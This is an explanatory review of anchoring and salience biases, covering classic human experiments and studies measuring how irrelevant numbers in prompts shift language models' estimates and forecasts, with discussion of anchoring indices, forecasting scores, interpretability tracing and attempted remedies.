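# Salience and anchoring biases in language models' numerical estimates and forecasts

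## Number biases in people and how language models give estimates

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, asked students at Berkeley to estimate the length of the Mississippi River, which is a little over 2,300 miles. Students who first judged whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles. The median was 1,500 miles among students who first compared it with 2,000 miles, and 800 miles among those who saw no number.

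Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People now ask them for quantities and for the probabilities of future events, and some of the answers inform decisions in finance, public health and policy. A number in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, can shift these answers too, as can the fame of the things in question and the frequency of names and numbers in the training text. Most of the terms for these influences, and many of the experiments, come from research on human judgment.

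### Anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The wheel's number is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no information about the answer. Moving toward an informative anchor, such as a market price or a crowd's forecast, can be sensible because it does carry some information.

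People also make their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, far below the correct answer of 40,320, presumably because the students multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. Anchoring may also affect judgments of probability. Most subjects preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, which has a probability of 0.48, rather than on a single draw with a probability of 0.50. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that subjects anchored on the 90 percent. They expected this bias to make people too optimistic about plans in which every step must succeed, and to underestimate the risk in systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if a single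 component does.

Jacowitz and Kahneman measured the size of the anchoring effect. A calibration group estimated 15 quantities without any anchor, and the experimenters set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. This made the anchors for each question equally extreme relative to the unanchored estimates, so results for different questions, such as a river's length and a city's population, could be pooled. Their anchoring index compares the gap between the answers given after high and low anchors with the gap between the anchors themselves.

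In the Mississippi and United Nations experiments, participants first say whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then give their own estimate. The comparison makes them consider the anchor as a possible answer. In mere exposure, a number is present on the page or in the room, but nobody asks participants about it. The two procedures are easy to confuse, but their replication results have been very different.

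Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put four of the 1995 questions to 36 samples of participants, most of them in the United States. All four questions produced a significant effect in all 36 samples. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups ranged from 1.17 standard deviations, for the distance from San Francisco to New York, to 2.42, for the number of babies born in the United States each day. To save time, however, the researchers left out the comparison and presented the anchor as a fact. They told one group that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and the other that it is lower than 45,500 feet, and the mean estimates were about 11,800 and 34,500 feet. Both statements are true, so participants could reasonably have taken them as hints. The result is therefore strong evidence that numbers in a question move answers, but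 weaker evidence that irrelevant numbers do.

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, estimates the average anchoring effect at 0.825 standard deviations. The average stays large after corrections for publication bias, but effects vary greatly. They were smaller or absent for numbers that people happened to see, for numbers on a different dimension from the estimate, and for random numbers. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment on incidental numbers with a much larger sample and found no effect.

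Pricing experiments with random numbers have also had mixed results. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy goods such as a cordless keyboard or a bottle of wine at a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. Students with higher digits then named higher maximum prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation and, in a summary that Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*, reported "very weak anchoring effects" for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. They had rolled dice in front of the participants, who therefore had little reason to suspect that the number meant something. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, though more famous, is thus a less reliable example of anchoring than the Mississippi one.

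The cause of anchoring is less clear than its existence. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust insufficiently, starting from the anchor and moving in the right direction but stopping too soon. Jacowitz and Kahneman added that people stop early because they have reached the near edge of the range they find plausible. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, objected that this explanation works only for anchors outside the plausible range. In an earlier experiment, prices of $65,900 and $83,900 had both shifted estimates for a house listed at $74,900, even though both were plausible.

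Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that anchoring works through selective recall, which they called selective accessibility. A person deciding whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles may picture the whole north–south extent of the United States, while a person given 200 miles may picture only Louisiana. The facts that come to mind during the comparison fit the anchor, and they are still easy to recall when the person makes an estimate. If so, an anchor should have much less effect when the second question is about something else. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 metres or 25 metres, and then asked them to estimate its height or its width, with a parallel set of questions about Cologne Cathedral. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the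 same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. This is evidence against the idea that the number alone produces the effect, though the figures are rough because each condition had only eight students.

Later tests have given neither account much support. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, did not find the pattern that the selective recall theory predicts. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested whether people in a hurry end up closer to the anchor, as they should if they adjust step by step. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, they did not. In the first study, on the lengths of rivers, estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones, and a time limit made no significant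 difference. These results are not conclusive, because participants with the limit worked about twice as fast but reported no more time pressure than the others, and the anchoring effect itself was inconsistent or absent in two of the four studies. Still, psychologists have no agreed theory of anchoring in people, so finding the effect in a language model does not by itself show that it arises the same way as in people.

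### Availability and salience

Availability means judging how common or how large something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman considered it a useful rule because people generally recall members of large classes faster. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. They asked people how many committees of two could be formed from a group of ten, and how many committees of eight. The answer is 45 in both cases, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. The median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Small committees are easy to construct mentally, while large ones overlap confusingly. Fame similarly distorts judgments of frequency by making examples easier to recall.

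Salience is how readily something comes to notice or to mind, regardless of how much it matters to the question, and it is one of the things that make examples available. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that seeing a house burn raises a person's estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire in the local paper does, although each is evidence of only one fire. In risk assessment, they argued, a planner who can vividly imagine many mishaps will think an expedition very dangerous, while one who fails to imagine a possible danger will leave it out of the estimate. A language model's training text is similarly uneven. It mentions some people, places and disasters far more often than others, and the amount of text about a kind of event need not match how often the event occurs.

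### How a model produces a number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word, or one or several digits. From all the tokens so far it computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that spreads out the probabilities when high and concentrates them on the top candidates when low. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the probability of the answer "45" is the probability of "4", times the probability of "5" after "4", times the probability that the number ends there. The procedure has no separate stage for estimation. Every token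 in the prompt, including any anchor, is an input to every step.

A researcher can get an estimate from this process by taking the number the model states in a single answer, sampling many answers, or examining the token probabilities directly. The choice of method matters for detecting anchoring. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model has to answer the United Nations question and each possible answer is one token.

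| Answer (percent) | Probability with no anchor | Probability after a high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

At the lowest temperature, the software takes the most probable token, so the stated number is 25 in both columns and the anchor seems to have no effect. But the token probabilities give a mean of 31 without the anchor and 32.25 with it, a small but definite shift. Repeated samples at a temperature of 1 would slowly approach the same two means. With a hundred answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2, nearly as large as the effect, so an experimenter could easily miss the effect or get its sign wrong.

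Token probabilities also have drawbacks. Many commercial services return only text, without the probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the probability a model assigns to the token "Yes" may differ from the percentage it writes when asked for one. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps have often already determined the number. The token probabilities for the answer then reflect only that line of reasoning, so repeated runs are needed to measure how much the number would change with different reasoning.

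### Model forecasters and how to score them

A forecasting system in 2026 usually does more than answer a prompt. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The system starts with a question, a date by which the answer will be known, and whatever information is admissible at the time. The model then chooses an action, such as a news search, a calculation or a call to a statistical model, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it gives a probability or a distribution over quantities. In the simplest systems, a language model can only answer the question in its prompt. More complex systems search the open web or combine the work of several models, for example by taking the median of several independent answers. Each search may add new numbers to the text from which the model produces its forecast, so anchors can come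 from search results as well as from the user's question.

These additions do not guarantee better forecasts. Xu and colleagues cite a study of numerical forecasting in which several systems did as well or better after the researchers removed the language model. Language models are more useful when the evidence is in prose, as with elections, policy announcements or reports of an outbreak.

The usual measure for forecasts of events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 for the same event. Both forecasts say the event is more likely than not. If it happens, the first scores 0.2025 and the second 0.0025. If it does not, they score 0.3025 and 0.9025. The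 more confident forecast is therefore better by 0.2 if the event happens and worse by 0.6 if it does not.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who says 0.8 on ten questions is calibrated on them if eight of the events happen, and has a Brier score of 0.16. If only six happen, the score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 0.5. Skill also requires distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones. Someone who always gives the base rate, the past frequency of events of that kind, may be well calibrated and still unable to do this.

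Calibration also depends on elicitation, the procedure used to get an estimate from a person or a model. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. The group named values that they thought had a 10 percent chance of being above or below the truth. The values missed in that direction 24 percent of the time, so the group was too confident. A second group received the first group's median values and stated the odds for each. Unbiased answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median answer was 3 to 1, and this group turned out to be too cautious. Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to anchoring. They argued that the first group started from its best guess and adjusted too little, while the second started from the stated value or from even odds.

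Li and colleagues tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events. Each model saw only the question and could not search for information. On questions resolved from mid-2025 on, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), a small but real improvement over the roughly 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate. The smaller of two Qwen models did worse than the base rate, and the larger one did not differ from it significantly.

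That experiment had no human competitors, and the comparisons with people that Li and colleagues cite are older. In 2024, a retrieval system came close to the accuracy of forecasting crowds, and a pool of 12 models rivalled a crowd on 31 questions. In 2025, expert forecasters still beat the leading models on ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting skill. Other work that year found that the gap between models and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had narrowed but not closed. These results cover models released in 2025 or earlier and may well understate what the systems of late 2026 can do.

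## Measuring how far an anchor moves an estimate

### The anchoring index

Many studies of anchoring in language models borrow the anchoring index that Jacowitz and Kahneman devised for people:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a model judges whether a river is longer or shorter than an anchor value, then estimates the river's length. The anchor is 100 kilometres in half the runs and 300 kilometres in the other half. If the median estimates are 140 and 220 kilometres, the anchoring index is (220 − 140) / (300 − 100) = 0.4, meaning the estimates are 40 percent as far apart as the anchors.

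An index of 0 means the two medians are equal. An index of 1 means they differ by as much as the anchors do, as they would if the model repeated each anchor. A negative index means the high anchor led to the lower answer, which is called reverse anchoring. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for people.

The index compares the anchored answers only with each other, so it may not show the effect of each anchor. If the model's median answer without an anchor is 150, the low anchor moved it by 10 out of a possible 50, or 0.2, and the high anchor moved it by 70 out of a possible 150, or 0.47. The combined figure of 0.4 doesn't show that difference. If both anchors had raised the answer to 400, the index would be 0 despite the large effect.

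Averages over many questions depend on how researchers treat negative values. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) takes the absolute value of each index because models sometimes moved away from the anchors. Two questions with indices of 0.3 and −0.3 then average 0.3 instead of 0, and random variation always counts as anchoring. The paper also drops the highest and lowest 15 percent of answers and caps each index at 1. It counts a question as anchored only if the two groups of answers differ significantly and the index is above 0.4, so a model with an index of 0.39 on every question would have an anchoring rate of zero.

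For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, ratios are more informative than differences. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a logarithmic version of the index, calculated separately for each question:

log anchoring index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

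For the river, this is ln(220/140) / ln(300/100) = 0.452/1.099, or about 0.41. The two versions give nearly the same result here because the numbers are fairly close together. With anchors of 1,000 and 1,000,000 and answers of 10,000 and 100,000, the ordinary index is only 0.09, while the logarithmic one is 0.33. The logarithmic version works only for positive numbers. Jhang's anchors were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. The smallest index Jhang considered worth detecting was 0.1, which with these anchors corresponds to answers about 8 percent apart.

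### Relative error and changes in the distribution

The anchoring index needs two anchors. Relative error needs only an anchored answer and an unanchored one:

relative error = mean of |anchored answer − unanchored answer| / |unanchored answer|

Huang and colleagues used relative error for questions that followed an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." They asked each question 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, and paired the answers. If an unanchored answer is 150, an anchored answer of 220 gives an error of 0.47. An anchored answer of 80 gives the same error, even if the anchor was 300, because relative error does not show the direction of the shift. It also does not depend on the size of the anchor, so a shift of 70 counts the same after an anchor of 300 as after one of 3,000.

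Relative error can be large even when an anchor has no effect. Suppose a model answers either 100 or 200 with equal probability, whatever the prompt. Half the pairs of answers will match, a quarter will give an error of 1 and a quarter an error of 0.5, for an average of 0.375. Huang and colleagues treat values above 0.2 as anchoring if the difference is also significant in a paired t-test. The test would screen out most cases like this one, but the reported size of a real effect would still include random variation.

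Total variation distance compares whole distributions of answers. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Here p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities of answer i without and with the anchor. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. In the earlier United Nations example, the high anchor moved 0.05 of the probability from 20 percent to 45 percent, so the distance is 0.05. Other changes to the same starting distribution give the same distance with very different effects on the mean:

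| Change after the anchor | Total variation distance | Change in mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 moves from 20 to 45 | 0.05 | +1.25 |
| 0.05 moves from 20 to 25 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| 0.05 moves from 45 to 20 | 0.05 | −1.25 |

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, checked how much this matters by calculating the probabilities that six models gave to nine candidate answers for each of 50 questions from a public collection of human anchoring data. Across the models, 82.5 percent of the shifts in the mean were toward the anchor. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only half the shifts after low anchors were toward the anchor, no better than chance. In such cases, total variation distance may reflect general instability rather than anchoring. The result also depends on which candidates the researchers supply. For Mahatma Gandhi's age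 at death, the candidates ran from 64 to 79, which were also the two anchors, so no estimate could go beyond them.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, measure anchoring in two ways. The first is the change in the mean answer as a share of the candidate range, with a minus sign for downward shifts. The second is how far the anchor narrows the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the anchor. All four models they tested showed anchoring on average by both measures, but the rank correlation between the measures across questions ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, depending on the model and the anchor. The questions most affected by anchoring can therefore differ depending on which measure is used.

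Some studies report the share of the variance in answers that the anchor explains. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), a study of six models that score images, the share ranged from 18 to 77 percent. This share depends on what else varies in the test, so the same shift in scores would explain more of the variance among images of similar quality than among images of very different quality.

### Design choices that decide the result

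An anchored prompt usually adds a sentence as well as a number, and that sentence's wording and topic may also change the answer. Owusu and colleagues therefore used a control prompt that kept the sentence but replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), on models that grade work, includes a plain control, a condition that only frames the work as a revision, and one with a full template of earlier scores and other details. Grades were generally lower with the full template than with the framing alone, but the template contains more than a score, so even this difference does not isolate the number's effect.

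To test whether a model considers where a number comes from, Jhang presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source, then subtracted the index for the random-number condition from the index for the reliable-source condition. A large difference means that the model relies more on numbers with a credible source, but not that its answers are more accurate, because the figures presented as reliable were also wrong by a factor of 1.5.

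The index depends on how far apart the anchors are, because the gap between them is its denominator. Suppose the river anchors were 10 and 3,000 instead of 100 and 300, and the answers were 130 and 250. The gap between the answers would grow from 80 to 120, but the index would fall from 0.4 to 0.04. In human studies, researchers usually set anchors by the spread of unanchored answers. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* gives one standard deviation above and below the mean as the usual choice, which for a normal distribution is almost the same as Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15th and 85th percentiles. This does not work for a model that always gives the same answer, because its answers have no spread. Jhang instead based the anchors on the true answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, kept the gap between the anchors constant and varied their values. Neither method makes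 the anchors equally extreme relative to the model's unanchored answer.

How the anchor is presented also matters. Huang and colleagues used both comparison questions, which stay in the conversation when the model gives its estimate, and mere exposure to an unrelated number. These two methods replicate very differently in people, so a single average over both would be hard to interpret. Wording can also matter within the same procedure. *Don't Look at the Numbers* compared four ways of phrasing an anchor in three models, and all four shifted the scores, but by different amounts. One phrasing led Qwen3-VL-4B to copy an anchor of 8 completely, while presenting the number as other people's opinion generally had the weakest effect.

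An anchor is likely to have little effect on a model's estimate when the model can already answer the question accurately. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had a median index of 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. The average index can therefore depend on the mix of questions. If a model has an index of 0 on half the questions and 0.9 on the others, its mean is 0.45, which is well within the human range even though none of the questions produced a human-like result.

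Question sets also go out of date as newer models can answer more of the questions. Huang and colleagues chose questions for their SynAnchors dataset that common models of the time could not answer. In 2026, Jhang drew 30 of the study's 50 test questions from it and first screened the models for questions they could already answer. Three of the six configurations, GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, failed the screening, so Jhang reported their anchoring results descriptively, without hypothesis tests. Classic experiments may also be in a model's training text, so Valencia-Clavijo ran the United Nations question as a check but left it out of the totals.

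Repeated sampling shows how much of a shift is chance, but researchers still have to summarise the answers. In Bose's tests on invented quantities, 3 to 4 percent of the answers were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor. Such answers would dominate a mean, so Bose used medians. But if a model copies the anchor in 40 percent of runs and is unaffected in the rest, the median may not change at all. Some models' answers hardly vary. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* asked five models about a pricing scenario, 20 times with each anchor. It reports an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, while the other three gave the same answer every time. Twenty identical answers give little more information than one and may hide a small shift, as in the United Nations example.

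Repeating each question more times also cannot make up for having too few questions. Answers to the same question resemble each other, and an anchor's effect may vary widely between questions. Suppose a researcher asks 50 questions 100 times under each anchor, and the true indices of the questions have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average index is at least 0.5/√50, or about 0.07. Treating the 100 repetitions as independent evidence would give 0.5/√5,000, or about 0.007, and make the result look ten times as precise as it is. A better method is a bootstrap over questions, which repeatedly draws a random set of questions, each with all its answers, and recalculates the result. Jhang did this 5,000 times, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* resampled whole tasks in a similar way. A t-test on 100 answers to one question can show that an anchor moved those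 answers, but it is not evidence about other questions.

### Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro tested how much such choices matter together by running an anchoring experiment in every combination of the following:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question: a human-like persona, an incentive, or none
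- three distances between the anchor and the answer
- three ways of delivering the anchor: in a comparison question, embedded in the text, or incidental
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, which either kept or excluded them

This makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from strongly negative to more than 1. Depending on the specification chosen, a researcher could conclude that language models anchor as people do, do not anchor, or move away from anchors. A researcher could also create what Vaccaro calls an "illusion of robustness" by reporting the same finding in three models from different families after selecting those three from a larger set.

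Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. The full range of results probably overstates the uncertainty of a careful study. It combines results from comparison questions and incidental numbers, and these two kinds of anchor need not give the same index. Each specification also covers only one of the five questions. Averages over all five could not have a wider range than the single-question results and would probably have a narrower one. Some of the most extreme of the 2,430 results will also be due to chance.

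A study that uses one prompt gives little evidence about how models respond to other prompts. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* concludes from its pricing scenario that anchoring depends on the model. That may well be true, but a different product, wording or pair of anchors could have changed which models appeared to be affected.

Vaccaro proposes preregistration as a remedy, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. For experiments on models, this would include the exact model versions, the settings, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome measure and the rules for excluding or repeating answers. Researchers would also disclose how many prompts and models they had tried in pilot tests. If they planned to vary the prompt or the model, they would list every variant in advance and report all the results.

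The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse, because researchers can easily try many versions and report only one. Publishing the code does not solve this, since it lets others repeat the final version without revealing the earlier attempts. Vaccaro's argument is persuasive, but preregistration has limits. Researchers can still try many versions first and register afterwards, and readers must trust them to disclose pilot tests. A registered prompt is also only one prompt, which Vaccaro would address by registering a set of specifications and a rule for combining the results.

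Jhang preregistered the study's hypotheses, screening rules and smallest effects of interest on October 22, 2026, before the main data collection. The study did not go entirely to plan. For example, after a file-permission error interrupted one session, Jhang decided to keep its 359 completed results. Because the plan was public, readers can see that this decision came later and judge whether it matters.

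## How strongly irrelevant numbers in the prompt shift models

### The SynAnchors experiments

The SynAnchors dataset has 60 comparison questions and 40 questions that test mere exposure to an unrelated number. Huang and colleagues started from a few seed questions, generated more with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and had people select questions and look up the answers.

One comparison question asks how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use each year. The answer is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. All the comparison anchors are between half and twice the accepted answer, so they are wrong but believable. The exposure numbers can be much further off. One prompt mentions 514 phone notifications and then asks how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. The answer is about 15. Some comparison questions ask for a preference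 instead of a fact, such as how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket. A price in the prompt is a reasonable clue to what tickets cost, so moving toward it is not clearly a mistake.

Eleven models answered each question 100 times per condition, but budget limits cut Qwen3's comparison runs to 30. The instructions were to give only a number and never refuse, so only the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, could reason before answering. A question counted as anchored if the shift was significant and the index was above 0.4 (for exposure questions, the relative error had to be above 0.2 instead).

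| Model | Mean index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Exposure questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
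| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The larger models and the reasoning models were generally less affected, but the 60.5 percent for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is misleading. The model so often failed to give a usable answer that, judging by the percentages, only 2 of the 60 comparison questions counted toward its total. Its figure therefore comes almost entirely from exposure questions, while GPT-4o's 27.3 percent is based mostly on comparison questions. On comparison questions alone, the models' figures span a narrower range, and Mistral-7B has the highest.

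Huang and colleagues take 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual index for people and conclude that most of the models anchored at least as much as people do. Six of the 11 models average above 0.4, but the five below it include the three strongest models. Using absolute values also inflates the averages, and the human figures come from different questions. The comparison shows little more than that the effects are roughly as large in models as in people.

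The exposure results are weaker evidence. The control prompt had no extra sentence, so the added wording may account for some of the shifts, and relative error also counts shifts away from the irrelevant number. GPT-4o and the two reasoning models shifted on 5 to 15 percent of exposure questions, but these figures may overstate how often the number pulled their answers toward it.

Newer models have superseded all 11. The results describe models from 2024 and 2025 and are most useful for comparing procedures and remedies.

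### Where the anchor acts in the network, and attempts to remove it

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Attention modules move information between tokens, and feed-forward modules process each token separately. Huang and colleagues traced the anchor's influence through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B with a method called activation patching, which uses three runs:

- The clean run processes the prompt normally and stores the internal values at every layer.
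- The corrupted run adds noise to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower", which changes the probabilities of the answer.
- The restored run repeats the corrupted run but puts back one stored value, for one token at one layer.

If restoring that value brings the answer probabilities close to those of the clean run, that token mattered at that layer. The measure of recovery is

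recovery = D(clean ‖ corrupted) − D(clean ‖ restored)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

In the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the early layers but not from the middle of the network onward. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", barely mattered at any layer. Huang and colleagues call the effect shallow and suggest that other information can dilute it. But they traced only ten questions in one model, all chosen because they had shown anchoring, so the results don't show what happens when an anchor fails to shift the estimate. The effect may also seem to fade early because attention has already copied the number's influence to later tokens, where the model produces its answer. Restoring the value at the anchor's position would then do nothing in the middle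 layers, even if the number still determined the estimate.

A different method also gave unclear results. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer probabilities of six open models. Most shifts in the answers were toward the anchor, but stronger anchoring did not necessarily come with a larger contribution from the part of the prompt containing the anchor.

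Huang and colleagues then tried seven remedies on two of the models. This table gives the percentage of all questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Request to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Relevant background fact | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Second attempt at the answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
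| Contrast between final layer and a lower early layer | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Contrast between final layer and a higher early layer | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| Own criteria first, then the answer | 24.7 | 40.8 |

With at most 100 questions per model, a change of three percentage points is about three questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Most of the larger changes are for the worse. Adding background facts raised the share of anchored exposure questions in Llama from 29 to 62 percent, perhaps because the facts often contain numbers themselves. For a question about plastic packaging in Britain, the added fact was that the country has about 27.8 million households. The result for further training understates any benefit because the total includes the training questions at their old scores.

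In the last remedy, the model had up to 128 tokens to decide how it would judge the answer if nobody had supplied a reference value. This reduced the share of anchored comparison questions from 38 to 19 percent in Llama and from 43 to 34.5 percent in Qwen. On exposure questions the share rose in both models, including from 35 to 50 percent in Qwen. The instruction to set aside a reference value makes sense after a comparison question but has no obvious meaning when the only number is the count of notifications on a phone.

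Reasoning without such a prompt may help for a similar reason. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning when the anchor did not shift its answer. This correlation does not show that mentioning the anchor less reduces its effect, since a model that can estimate a quantity independently has less need to mention the anchor.

### Plausible numbers and meaningless ones

In SynAnchors, the comparison anchors are believable values for the quantity and the model has to consider them, while the exposure numbers belong to something else and the model can ignore them. The difference between the two sets of results, such as 37 against 13 percent in GPT-4o, could therefore come from plausibility or from the procedure. AnchorBench, which Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026, addresses this problem. According to Jhang, it separates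 plausible from irrelevant anchors and tests them across different pathways in the prompt.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) provides a purer test of whether a meaningless number shifts a model's estimates. It tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for predefined options instead of text. The prompt gave the sum of two dice and then described a shoplifting case, and Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. With 500 responses for each possible sum, the average sentence was 6.34 months after a sum of 2 and 6.81 months after a sum of 12. The average fell between sums of 2 and 4 and generally increased from 5 onward.

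The experiment copies a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues, in which legal professionals threw the dice themselves. Their average sentence was 5.28 months after they rolled a sum of 3 and 7.81 months after a sum of 9, a difference of 2.53 months. Jev's difference for the same two sums was 0.30 months. Dividing each difference by 6, the gap between the sums, gives an index of about 0.42 for the professionals and 0.05 for Jev.

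Even this small effect is limited as evidence. Each of Jev's sentences is an average of the options, weighted by the probabilities it gave them, so it can reflect shifts too small to change which option is most probable. Jev's confidence was also low, averaging at most 17.6 percent for any sum, which means its probabilities were widely spread. All 5,500 responses concern a single case. They measure the effect on that case very precisely, but another crime or scale could give a different result.

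### Scores, budgets and error counts

In applied work, a number in the prompt usually looks relevant, even when an experimenter has chosen it at random. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 30 biases in 20 models with 30,000 pairs of prompts about management decisions. In the anchoring test, a manager must allocate a resource, such as a budget for promoting a new telephone service on social media. One prompt in each pair asks for an allocation between 0 and 100 percent in steps of ten. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage, such as 87 percent.

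Malberg and colleagues found evidence of each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models, which ranged from 1 billion to more than 175 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Their bias score has the advantage of being the same for all 30, but it is a poor measure of practical importance. It is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance, so a change from one step away to none gets the same score as a change from eight steps away to none. These scenarios also have no correct budget, and a manager might reasonably take the question about 87 percent as a hint from a superior.

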